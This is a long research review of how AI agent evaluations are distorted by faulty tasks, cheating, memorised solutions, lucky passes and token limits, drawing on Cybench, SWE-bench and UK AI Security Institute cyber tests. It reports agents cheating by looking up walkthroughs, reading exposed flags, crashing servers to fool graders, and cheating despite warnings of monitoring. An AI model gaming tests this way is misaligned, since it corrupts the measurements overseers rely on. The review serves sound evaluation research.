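An evaluator can reduce the bias by looking for faults before looking at results. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, did this with the airline policy in τ²-bench, a later version of the test, and found 15 ambiguous points by reading only the policy text. Cao then used failed attempts to identify seven tasks that the ambiguities affected. Removing these tasks raised GPT-5's success rate from 60.0% to 64.5% and two other models' rates by less than one percentage point. These gains are much smaller, but Cao removed fewer tasks, counted single attempts and excluded answer keys that plainly contradict the policy. Agents passed one of the seven tasks in 9 of 12 attempts, so a search for low scores would have missed it. The test's maintainers later revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven.

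A better solution is to repair the tasks and run the agents again. Yano and colleagues repaired six airline tasks for their Japanese version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on them rose from 27.8% to 77.8%. The model did worse in Japanese on the tasks that needed no repair, so the change of language doesn't explain the rise. The faults had evidently hidden some of the model's ability.

Several weaker models did worse on the repaired tasks than on the faulty originals. Across all 11 models compared, the average score was 42% on the repaired tasks and 70% on the other tasks. The sample is small, with 18 attempts per model on the repaired tasks, but it suggests that faulty tasks can also be harder than average. If so, scoring agents only on the remaining tasks would inflate most of their scores. An evaluator who can't repair and rerun the faulty tasks should at least publish scores with and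 without them, and the reason for each removal.

### Whether AI judges only move the problem

Kirgis and colleagues discuss an objection to doing this at scale. If evaluators can't trust an automatic score, they may have no more reason to trust a language model that applies a complicated rubric to a long transcript. Someone would have to evaluate the judge, then evaluate that evaluation, and so on. Judging is also expensive, and the money might be better spent on more attempts or more tasks.

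They reply that an imperfect reading still provides information that a score can't. Looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge. Judging also takes less compute, because a judge processes the full transcript only a few times, while an agent must process its growing record at every step.

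The point about cost is persuasive, because if the answer key is wrong, more attempts only give a more precise measurement of the wrong thing. Whether the point about competence holds depends on what the judge has to find. A judge can usually spot an open refusal in a few messages. To decide whether a task is faulty, it has to reconcile the policy, database, conversation and answer key, and the judges in the airline study were much less reliable at that. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. Each caught nearly all of the 25 tasks the researchers considered faulty, but 34% of GPT-5's flags and 27% of Claude's were on tasks the researchers considered sound.

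In that study, people made the final check and could review all 50 tasks. With thousands of transcripts, they could review only a sample. Their judgments would also need checking, since the Princeton-led and Amazon groups disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks.

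## Cybench solutions that were looked up, remembered or worked out

How much cheating a reader finds depends heavily on what they count as cheating. Three audits of Cybench transcripts put successful cheating at 0.3%, 3.4% and 37.1%. People have published solutions to many of the benchmark's 40 tasks, so an agent with internet access can look one up, and a model may remember one from its training data.

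*Every Model Cheats*, by Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode (2026), reports the highest figure, with signs of cheating in 78 of 210 passes. It cites the middle figure from the Meerkat study of April 2026, in which Stein, Brown and colleagues found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs. The lowest figure comes from CAISI's 2025 search of its old test logs.

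### CAISI's definition and its AI reviewers

Hamin and Edelman describe CAISI's search in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. They define cheating as solving a task through a gap between what the evaluator wants to measure and how the task works in practice, in a way that undermines the measurement. According to CAISI's *Background* to the search, a solution counts as cheating if it violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended.

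CAISI sorts cheating into two categories. In *solution contamination*, the agent gets information that reveals the solution and that it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. On Cybench, agents found published walkthroughs. Blocking the internet would not have prevented every case, because agents also found a flag in a configuration file that someone had accidentally left within their reach. In *grader gaming*, the agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. CAISI saw this on CVE-Bench, where an agent has to attack a server through one specified flaw. Some agents instead overloaded the server until it stopped responding, and the scorer counted this as a pass. Such passes made up 4.8% of the CVE-Bench logs.

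CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used three language models as reviewers. As CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes, each reviewer received the transcript, the official score, the intended solution and a rubric. The rubric listed the known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what did and didn't count, and had a category for any other cheating. A separate label marked cheating that had led directly to a successful solution.

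For each suspected case, a reviewer gave a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI counted cases with an average confidence of at least 5. If a reviewer that finds nothing counts as zero, one fully confident reviewer would raise the average to only 3.3, so at least two would have to notice the problem.

The reviewers became much more reliable once they knew the intended solution, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Flags can be hidden in many places, and reviewers who didn't know the intended solution kept mistaking proper solutions for shortcuts. In the depot task, for example, such a reviewer might think the agent cheated by opening the administrator's note, although that is the intended solution. CAISI gives no error rates from before or after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

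People checked every successful case that CAISI reported, which removed false alarms, but nobody measured how many cases the reviewers missed. CAISI therefore calls 0.3% a lower bound.

### Why the figures differ so much

| | CAISI | Meerkat study | Kouremetis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 0.3% of all attempts | 16 of 464 passes (3.4%) | 78 of 210 passes (37.1%) |
| Share of all attempts | 0.3% | – | 78 of 506 (15.4%) |
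| Models with a cheated pass | 2 of 11 | 4 | 20 of 22 |
| What made a pass count | Cheating led directly to the solution | A public write-up or overwritten tests solved the task | Any attempt to cheat during the run |

Kouremetis and colleagues ran 22 models once on each of 23 tasks, for a total of 506 attempts. The models passed 210 of these, a pass rate of 41.5%. What the paper calls the solve rate counts only the 132 passes without signs of cheating, and is 26.1%. Both percentages are correct, and the paper's counts for each model and each task add up to the same totals.

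The choice of denominator explains part of the gap between Dreadnode's figure and CAISI's. Dreadnode's published percentage is more than 120 times CAISI's, but the ratio falls to about 50 when both are measured against all attempts. The denominator explains none of the gap between Dreadnode's figure and the Meerkat study's, because both are shares of passes.

Which models were tested probably matters more. In CAISI's logs, GPT-5 made three of the four successful look-ups and o3 made the other, and both were among the newest models there. Dreadnode tested mostly models from 2026. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is the only model that appears in both audits. CAISI found no successful look-up by it, and it was the only one of Dreadnode's 22 models that never tried to cheat.

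Agents in both audits could reach the internet through the command line or Python, but Dreadnode's also had tools for searching the web and reading pages. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that rules against cheating may have held down the figures in other evaluations. That can't explain CAISI's low figure, because CAISI admits that its Cybench instructions did not forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs.

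Dreadnode also used only the 23 tasks of medium difficulty. Agents have less reason to cheat on easy tasks, so leaving those out raises the rate. But this can't account for the whole gap either. Even if all 22 models had honestly solved all of the other 17 tasks, a very generous assumption, 78 of the 584 passes (13%) would still be cheated.

The definition of cheating may have had a large effect. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a search for a write-up as cheating even if it returned nothing. If a model found nothing and then solved the task itself, they would have recorded a "cheated pass", but CAISI would not have counted it as cheating. Cheating often failed to help, since 89 of the 167 attempts that involved it failed.

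Dreadnode's labels will contain some errors as well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript, a text search looked for signs of cheating that it had missed, and people settled the remaining disagreements. The researchers added the text search because the model overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. They did not measure the accuracy of the finished system.

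A stricter standard requires positive evidence of an attack. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) applied it to six models on four benchmarks in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*. On Cybench, 31.0% of the recovered flags had neither evidence of an attack nor a verified chain of reasoning behind them. Across the four benchmarks, most of the unsupported flags were exposed where the agent could read them (151 cases, compared with 17 for memory and look-up together). An agent that reads an exposed flag may not have broken any rule, but its pass is still invalid.

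### What agents could do when told not to cheat

Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the test with each of two added instructions. In the standard one, they told the agent to exploit the actual vulnerability and not to search for the solution or read the flag from the test's own files. In the severe one, they said that the evaluation was monitored, listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The share of attempts that involved cheating fell from 33.0% to 18.6% with the standard instruction and to 8.5% with the severe one.

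Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating under the severe instruction. Web cheating fell from 161 attempts to 25, but attempts to find answers in the test's infrastructure rose from 15 to 20. In one run, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a write-up, wrote that it should not read the write-up, and then read it about 80 messages later when its approach kept failing. The UK AI Security Institute also found that every model it checked for cheating in cyber tests tried to cheat at least once.

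The instructions also reveal a problem with the solve rate. The table shows how many of the passes on the 23 tasks were clean.

| | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 19 | 20 of 20 | 14 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 9 | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 7 of 8 |
| All models | 132 of 210 | 174 of 204 | 174 of 185 |

The total for the standard instruction covers 21 models, because Grok 4.20 mostly stopped without doing anything and the researchers excluded its run.

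Kouremetis and colleagues say that cheating inflated Opus 4.8's score by a factor of 2.4, from 8 tasks to 19. But Opus 4.8 solved 20 tasks cleanly when asked to, so it had looked up answers to tasks it could solve. Much of GPT-5.4's supposed fivefold inflation also came from tasks it could solve. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and the researchers estimate that chance alone can change a model's result by about four tasks. Chance is an unlikely explanation for Opus 4.8's 12 extra clean solves, or for the 42 extra clean solves across all models under the severe instruction. However, the warnings may have made some cheating harder to spot.

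For a dangerous capability assessment, the uncorrected score of 19 would have been the better guide to Opus 4.8's abilities. A pass obtained by cheating doesn't show whether the model can do the task, so scoring it as a failure can hide a real ability, as can scoring a refusal as a failure.

Some cheated passes did hide a model's inability to solve the task. No model solved failproof or robust-cbc cleanly in 65 attempts at each, though agents passed them 18 times in total. The robust-cbc result may depend on the set-up, because all six models in Milner and colleagues' study recovered its flag, which was exposed in their version.

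The best remedy is to remove the leak and run the task again. Anthropic did this in 2026 for BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for hard-to-find facts. Because agents are supposed to search, only pages that give away the test's answers are a problem. According to a correction to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company blocked the leaks and reran 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. The model still answered eight correctly.

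Anthropic reports that only five of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 11 rerun answers held up, which lowered its multi-agent score from 82.62% to 82.07%. For Sonnet's single-agent score, the company marked nine flagged answers wrong without rerunning them, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. That second correction was probably too harsh, since 13 of all 22 rerun answers held up.

### Signs of memory in a transcript

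A scanner for look-ups won't detect a solution the model remembered, because the model didn't have to search for it. Readers have to look for less direct signs of recall.

The clearest sign that an agent remembered a solution is that the answer appears before the work needed to produce it. Milner and colleagues had language models find the first step at which each agent actually attacked the target, and compared it with the step where the flag first appeared. In one InterCode task, DeepSeek V4 Pro worked out that it needed to run a certain program, but the download failed every time and the local files were empty. It then called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag. The broken test environment, which would usually cause a spurious failure, showed in this case that the pass was invalid.

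Such a clear case is rare. In 127 of the 1,056 successful recoveries, the flag appeared only in the model's own reasoning. People judged that the model had remembered the flag in nine of these and worked it out in 115, as a person might decode a simple cipher without a computer. Treating every such flag as a memory would have been wrong about nine times out of ten. This mistake is easier to make when a developer hides part of a model's reasoning, since the hidden part may contain the work.

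Another sign is that the model recognises the competition a task came from. This is weak evidence, because a flag often begins with the competition's name. In one of Dreadnode's runs, Opus 4.8 recognised a task as a "known GlacierCTF 2023 challenge" but then had to search for the solution, so it apparently didn't know the answer.

Readers also notice steps that don't follow from anything the agent has seen, such as going straight to the faulty function in a large program. An expert may do the same after seeing many similar programs. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Reveree* that successful agents skipped more of the usual analysis than unsuccessful ones on picoCTF, a set of beginner-friendly hacking tasks. They suggest that the tasks are easy enough not to need it, though they also found that models had memorised some of the flags.

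Simple automatic checks do no better. Milner and colleagues tried to identify unsupported flags by looking at the command that first produced each one. Their check marked 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of the properly earned ones as unsupported, so it was almost useless.

None of these signs would reveal a model that remembers the method and carries it out again. Suppose a model has read a write-up of the depot task and remembers that the service never checks who owns a note. It could open the source code, point out the missing check and request the administrator's note. The transcript would look as if the model had found the flaw itself, and Milner and colleagues' procedure would count it as a genuine solve. The nine remembered flags are therefore best read as a minimum for the number of solves that relied on memory. The difference between remembering a flaw and finding one matters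 for a threshold like OpenAI's "Critical", which concerns flaws that nobody has written about yet.

### Tests that can separate memory from skill

The most direct test of memory is to ask a model for the flag without giving it the task's files. Benkraouda and colleagues gave models only the written task descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7 produced 7.4% of the picoCTF flags exactly, which is hard to explain except by memory. No model produced a complete flag on NYU CTF, a harder set.

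They also counted partial matches of four or more characters, which reached 25.9% on picoCTF. These are weaker evidence because many flags are readable phrases about the task, so a model could guess four characters of one. A model may also remember how to get a flag that it can't recite.

An evaluator can instead alter the task. Changing the flag, as in the depot example, catches only a model that remembers the string. To catch one that remembers the method, the evaluator has to change the flaw itself and then check that the new task can be solved. Zhang and colleagues supply a working solution script for every Cybench task, which helps with this check, but such scripts can also end up in training data or in an agent's search results.

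Most published tests make smaller changes. Benkraouda and colleagues took tasks that a model had solved once, changed the name or reworded the description, and ran them again. The success rate fell by no more than 5 percentage points on picoCTF, but by up to 30 points on NYU CTF. They read the drop as a sign that models rely partly on familiar surface features.

That reading is doubtful. Each task had one attempt before the change and one after, so some of the solved tasks would have failed the second time by chance. In Dreadnode's data, a task's outcome differed between conditions 18.9% of the time even when no cheating occurred in either. The drop was also larger on the benchmark where models could not recite the flags. If memory had caused the drop, it should have been smaller there. Running the unaltered tasks a second time would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance.

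Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, avoided this problem by running every version of a task five times for each of 13 model configurations. They used 16 tasks written in Python, two from Cybench and the rest from InterCode, and rewrote the code without changing what it did. Renaming everything in the code lowered the success rate only from 98.0% to 97.3%. Adding several kinds of useless code at once lowered it to 64.0%, and a program that scrambles and compresses code lowered it to 28.4%.

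Almost all failures came from running out of tokens, so the last two drops reflect the extra work the altered tasks required and don't show that the models had been relying on memory. If anything, the results suggest that few models were reciting flags, since a model that had memorized a flag could still give it when the code was scrambled. Three of the 16 tasks required little more than running the program, and nearly every model solved them in any form. Without those three, success on the scrambled tasks was only about 12%. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether models remembered the method, because a model that did could have failed on the scrambled code too.

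New tasks are the strongest protection against looked-up or remembered solutions. Zhang and colleagues chose competitions from 2022 to 2024, and nearly half of their tasks appeared after the training cutoffs of most models they tested. That protection is gone for models trained in 2026. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered agents in five live competitions, whose tasks had no published solutions yet. Three older models, including GPT-4.1, solved 6.3% of these tasks and 14.4% of those in NYU CTF, which date from 2017 to 2023.

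Memory may explain some of that gap, but differences in difficulty may too, because the live tasks were not the same as the old ones. Lee and colleagues also ran two of the models on the old tasks with an instruction not to use prior knowledge of them, and successes fell from 49 of 360 to 35. If the attempts were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The instruction may also have discouraged the models from using general knowledge they were allowed to use.

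New tasks don't stay safe for long either if agents can search the web, because contestants may publish solutions soon after a competition ends. When Lee and colleagues gave an agent web search on the old benchmark, its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, and the logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. An evaluator who wants to measure the effect of memory alone has to block such look-ups and compare old tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. One way to match tasks is by how long the first human team took to solve each one, which Cybench records.

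## Lucky passes among 1,136 successful software runs

An agent that has neither cheated nor remembered the answer may still have passed by luck. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) looks for such passes in software repair. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source Python programs. The agent edits the program, and the problem counts as solved if a set of tests passes.

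The researchers collected 2,614 transcripts from eight models on 60 of these tasks. They analysed the 47 tasks that agents had passed at least five times, which left 1,136 passes and 679 failures.

### How AgentLens grades a successful run

The researchers' software, AgentLens, labels each step of a transcript as exploration (reading and searching), implementation (editing the program), verification (running tests or rereading an edited file) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). It assigns labels using fixed rules that take earlier steps into account. For example, reading a file usually counts as exploration, but it counts as verification if the agent has already edited that file.

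AgentLens then builds a reference for the task by merging up to five other passing runs. It treats equivalent steps, such as two searches for the same text with different programs, as one step. Runs that begin alike share a path that branches where they diverge, so each route through the reference is one way an agent has solved the task.

The run being graded gets a score from 0 to 100:

score = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stages + 0.12 × order + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome

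Coverage is the share of steps on the closest route that also appear in the run. Coherence depends only on the run. It rises when the agent moves forward, for example from exploring to editing, and falls when it goes back or blindly repeats an action. The next three terms compare the run with the reference on the kinds of step it contains, the order of those kinds, and how well the individual steps line up. Outcome is 100 for every pass, which adds 10 points.

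A pass is "ideal" if it scores 70 or above, "solid" from 47 up to 70, and "lucky" below 47. Of the 1,136 passes, 229 were ideal (20.2%), 785 were solid (69.1%) and 122 were lucky (10.7%). The cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary. The researchers chose 70 by convention. They derived 47 from the cutoff that best separated passes from failures in an earlier set of 278 runs, but that cutoff applied to scores from a different formula.

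### Five mechanisms, not all of them luck

AgentLens also sorts the lucky passes automatically into five groups.

| Mechanism | Passes | Average steps | Passes with no verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 3.2 | 19 |
| Brute force | 42 | 35.6 | 17 |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | 12.1 | 18 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50.4 | 1 |
| Unusual but valid | 15 | 15.5 | 2 |

Brute force, where the agent keeps trying things until something works, comes closest to the ordinary meaning of luck. But trial and error alone doesn't distinguish lucky passes from ideal ones. Blind retries occurred in 44.5% of ideal passes and 39.3% of lucky ones, though they wasted more steps in the lucky ones (11.4 on average, compared with 2.7).

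In a minimal pass, the agent makes a quick edit and stops without checking it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal passes. An agent that finds the right fix in about three steps probably relied more on skill, or on memory of the published fix, than on luck. Excessive exploration isn't luck either. In one such run, GPT-4.1 fixed a bug, confirmed the fix with tests at step 43 and then kept exploring for 57 more steps.

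An incomplete fix passes because the tests don't cover what is missing. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes a patch to the mathematics library SymPy that passed the benchmark's tests but didn't raise an error where the correct fix does. Such a pass is invalid no matter how orderly the work was. But AgentLens labels fixes as incomplete by comparing steps with the reference, so the 41 cases are only suspected incomplete fixes.

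One lucky pass looks like a different problem. On a task from the Requests library, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the program. Either the record is missing an edit or the tests passed without one. This task accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes. Tests can be erratic. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) identified 34 problems in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, for which the same solution sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

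### Sound but unusual approaches

AgentLens can misjudge an agent that solves a task in its own way. Merging several solutions reduces this risk, and about 53% of passes took an unusual but orderly route, which generally scores as solid. However, a run that shares no steps with the reference can score at most 65, so it can never be rated ideal.

The 15 "unusual but valid" passes did worse than that. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, fixed it and checked the fix. The run scored 37 because it covered only 11.3% of the reference. Leaving out all 15 lowers the share of lucky passes from 10.7% to 9.4%.

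This weakness would matter more in hacking, which rewards unexpected routes. The method also needs several successes before it can grade one, so it would have no reference for the first success on a very hard task, which may matter most to a dangerous capability assessment.

### Rankings and validation

All eight models change position when ranked by the average score of their passes instead of by pass rate. GPT-4o rises from eighth to third, Claude Opus 4.6 falls from third to sixth, and GPT-4.1 falls from fifth to eighth. The share of passes rated lucky ranges from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

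The order was the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models had solved, which suggests that GPT-4o, which passed only 34.9% of its attempts, didn't rank well just because it solved only easy tasks. The ranking describes how tidily a model works when it succeeds and shouldn't be read as a ranking of capability.

To validate the step labels, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.933 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). AgentLens matched their consensus 93.8% of the time. This supports the labels for individual steps, but no people judged whether the 122 passes looked lucky.

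Sahoo and colleagues also checked whether passes score higher than failures when the formula leaves out the outcome. A randomly chosen pass outscored a randomly chosen failure about 77% of the time. Simply comparing each run with the most similar passing run did slightly better, at about 80%. When they rebuilt the references from other passing runs, the share of lucky passes was 8.3% instead of 10.7%, so the share depends partly on which runs go into the reference.

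It would be more useful to check whether a lucky pass predicts failure on the next attempt. The data include about five runs per model on each task, which might be enough, but the researchers don't report this comparison. Without it, a low score justifies reading the transcript but not discounting the pass.

### One success among many tries

An agent that rarely succeeds can also pass by luck if it gets many attempts. Its successful transcript may then look entirely competent, and readers can detect the luck only from the failed attempts.

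Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

The chance of at least one success is 64% with 50 attempts and 87% with 100. On a test with 40 such tasks, an agent that tried each task once would average less than one success. If the evaluator allowed ten attempts at each and counted any success, the agent would appear to have solved about seven.

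Inferring an agent's true success rate from its results is much less precise. If an agent succeeds once in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often wrong. *MobileCybench* (2026) gave agents two attempts at finding flaws in mobile apps under various conditions. The paper's counts imply that the first attempt succeeded in 63 of 250 cases, or 25%. If the attempts had been independent, about 44% of cases would have had at least one success, but only 31% did. Agents that succeeded the first time usually succeeded again (47 of 63 cases), while those that failed rarely succeeded on the second try (14 of 187).

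An unrelated coding benchmark that is also called *AgentLens* (2026) shows the same unevenness. In five runs of one model, 15 of the 32 test points passed every time, one failed every time and 16 varied. An evaluator should therefore estimate the chance of success for each task separately. An average success rate of 2% could mean that every task has a small chance of success, or that one task in 50 always succeeds and the rest never do, in which case retrying doesn't help.

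### Whether luck matters for danger

A model that succeeds only by luck can still be dangerous if an attacker can retry cheaply. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, models found the flag in 30% to 60% of runs on three challenges. The two security companies counted all three as solved because a run cost about $2 and an attacker would probably succeed within four or five runs without raising an alarm. At that price, an agent that succeeded in 2% of runs would cost about $100 per success, not counting the work of building the agent and choosing a target.

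But the attacker also has to recognise the success, which a flag makes easy. Wiz Research and Irregular found that without a clear signal like this, agents report false positives and exaggerate minor findings. An attacker might then have to check 50 confident reports to find the one that is true.

Failed attempts can also give the attacker away. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) warns that repeated runs may trigger detection when an intrusion is supposed to be covert. If p is the chance of success per attempt and d is the chance that a failure gets the attacker shut out, the chance of ever succeeding is

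p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

With p at 2% and d at 10%, this is only 17%, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. With p at 30% and the same d, it is 81%. An attacker who gets only one try succeeds with probability p.

Both arguments apply to a result in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, where the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. That is alarming for any network where an attacker can keep trying. But the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the result is weaker evidence about a well-guarded network.

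A transcript helps to tell these situations apart because it can show whether a single attempt contained hundreds of noisy guesses. Brute force that barely matters against an unwatched system could ruin an attack on a monitored one.

### Strategies that go with success

If some ways of working reliably led to success, a reader could use them to judge whether a pass was likely to be repeated. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) looked for such strategies in 1,634 transcripts from AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing published results). They used GPT-5 to flag transcripts in which the agent verified its work or recovered from an error.

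| | Success with verification | Without | Success with self-correction | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 76.7% | 55.3% | 75.6% | 51.6% |
| SciCode | 50.2% | 26.9% | 48.3% | 31.4% |
| CORE-Bench | 30.0% | 26.5% | 28.8% | 9.7% |

Both behaviours were associated with success on all three benchmarks. The largest ratio in these results is about 3, for self-correction on CORE-Bench, although the researchers' summary gives an upper end of 4.

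These figures don't show that either behaviour causes success. On SciCode, the rubric counted verification only if the agent wrote a test and its solution passed. A correct solution is more likely to pass, so the verification label partly measures success. Self-correction has the same problem, because an agent that tried to recover and failed is counted in the "without" group. The comparison also pools models and tasks, and stronger models may check their work more and solve more tasks.

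Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their analysis of failures. To find out whether an error caused a failure, they would have to return the agent to the point where the error occurred, correct it and let the agent continue, which they lacked the resources to do.

An easier experiment is to change the instructions. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, told GPT-5.2 to write new test files while it worked on SWE-bench Verified. It did so on 466 of the 488 tasks where it had previously written none. Its total stayed at 359 solved tasks, with 27 gained and 27 lost. When they told two other models not to write tests, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved nine fewer. Neither drop was statistically significant, though the true loss for each model could be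 about six percentage points.

This suggests that an evaluator shouldn't dismiss a pass just because the agent wrote no tests. It doesn't show that verification is useless, since the agents could still run existing tests or check their work in other ways. The gains and losses also show how much individual results can change while the total stays the same. The total can vary too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that, across 60,000 runs on the same benchmark, a score based on one attempt per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was chosen.

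## Long cyberattack runs and what a failed attempt can still show

A pass or fail mark is least informative for a long task, because an agent can complete most of an attack and still score zero. One example is "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network attack that AISI divides into 32 steps and estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average over ten attempts but never finished, so its pass rate was 0%, the same as for a model that couldn't complete the first step.

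An agent can also fail before it reaches the part of the task that the evaluator meant to test. The institute built another simulation, "Cooling Tower", around operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it, but got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the result is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model soon completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The newer version was stronger, so its success doesn't prove that the older one could have done the same, but the earlier failure was a poor predictor of how soon a model would succeed.

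### Counting steps

To give partial credit, the institute counts how many steps each attempt completes. Averages of these counts can mislead too. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over its ten attempts. If each of the three finished attempts counts as 32 steps, the other seven averaged about

(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) / 7 ≈ 17.7

steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's 16. Most of the gap between the two models therefore came from three attempts.

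An agent that has completed 22 of 32 steps (69%) may still be far from success, because it must complete every remaining step. If it has a 95% chance of completing each of the last ten, it will finish about 60% of the time. If the chance is 80% per step, it will finish about 11% of the time. If it can't do one of the steps at all, it will never finish.

Counting steps is also easiest when the evaluator knows the route. The AI Security Institute planted a route in The Last Ones, but its hardest simulation, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted route, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). For a task like Zero Energy, an evaluator would need more general milestones, such as gaining control of a first machine.

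### When the budget runs out

Many long attempts end because the agent has used up its tokens. According to the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. That is 12 times the limit in the institute's 2025 case study, and every model would have scored zero under that limit. Models were still making progress at 100 million tokens, the highest budget tested, so these results are lower bounds on the models' capability.

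The AI Security Institute found a similar effect on shorter hacking tasks in joint work with Irregular. Agents solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* illustrates the danger of testing with too small a budget with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points.

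A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for one that takes an hour. Time limits can have the same effect. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports median solution times on Zero Energy of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A 12-hour limit would have turned most of those successes into failures.

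More tokens don't always help, though. In the joint government tests, doubling Model E's budget barely changed its success rate. The institute and Irregular also found that the cost per success first falls as the budget grows and then rises, because the extra tokens increasingly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. If the success rate is still climbing when the budget runs out, the score is a lower bound. If it has levelled off, the agent is probably stuck, which is better evidence of inability, at least with that scaffold.

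### Whether the agent reached the step being tested

A larger budget doesn't show which ability an agent lacked. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) address this by marking the earliest point in a task when the agent has what it needs to use the ability being tested. They call reaching that point *exposure*. A failure before exposure, such as an early refusal, doesn't test the ability.

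The main task tests whether an agent can remember a piece of information and use it later. The agent has to find a randomly generated value in a small simulated network, carry out 2, 8 or 20 other actions, and then use the value to access the final result. Exposure occurs when the exact value appears in output the agent receives.

Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all 15 of its attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only five. In nine of its ten failures, Flash never found the value it needed to remember, so those failures aren't evidence of a poor memory. It found the value in the other six attempts and completed five of them.

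Shao and colleagues read the failed transcripts to find out why. In one, Flash kept trying to log in to a remote access service instead of exploring the web services, where the value was. Other failed attempts looked similar. They treated this as a hypothesis and tested it with an experiment. They had first tried reminding the agent of the value later in the task, but too few attempts got that far for the reminder to matter.

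In the main experiment, the researchers generated 92 versions of the task with eight intermediate actions. Flash attempted each version three times: once with a hint about which services were web services and which was for remote login, once with a neutral message of the same length, and once with no message. The hint didn't reveal the value or where to find it. The researchers repeated the experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same hint. After excluding pairs spoiled by software faults, they had 87 pairs for the older model and 91 for the newer one, each with one attempt using the hint and one using the neutral message.

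| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the value, neutral message | 57 of 87 (65.5%) | 90 of 91 (98.9%) |
| Found the value, hint | 83 of 87 (95.4%) | 72 of 91 (79.1%) |
| Completed the task, neutral message | 56 of 87 (64.4%) | 40 of 91 (44.0%) |
| Completed the task, hint | 82 of 87 (94.3%) | 28 of 91 (30.8%) |
| Completed the task after finding the value, all three conditions | 205 of 210 (97.6%) | 90 of 249 (36.1%) |

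In 32 pairs of the older model's runs, only one run found the value, and in 29 of those pairs it was the run given the hint rather than the neutral message. If the hint had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a million. This is strong evidence that confusion about the services caused many of the failures, whereas reading the transcripts could only suggest it.

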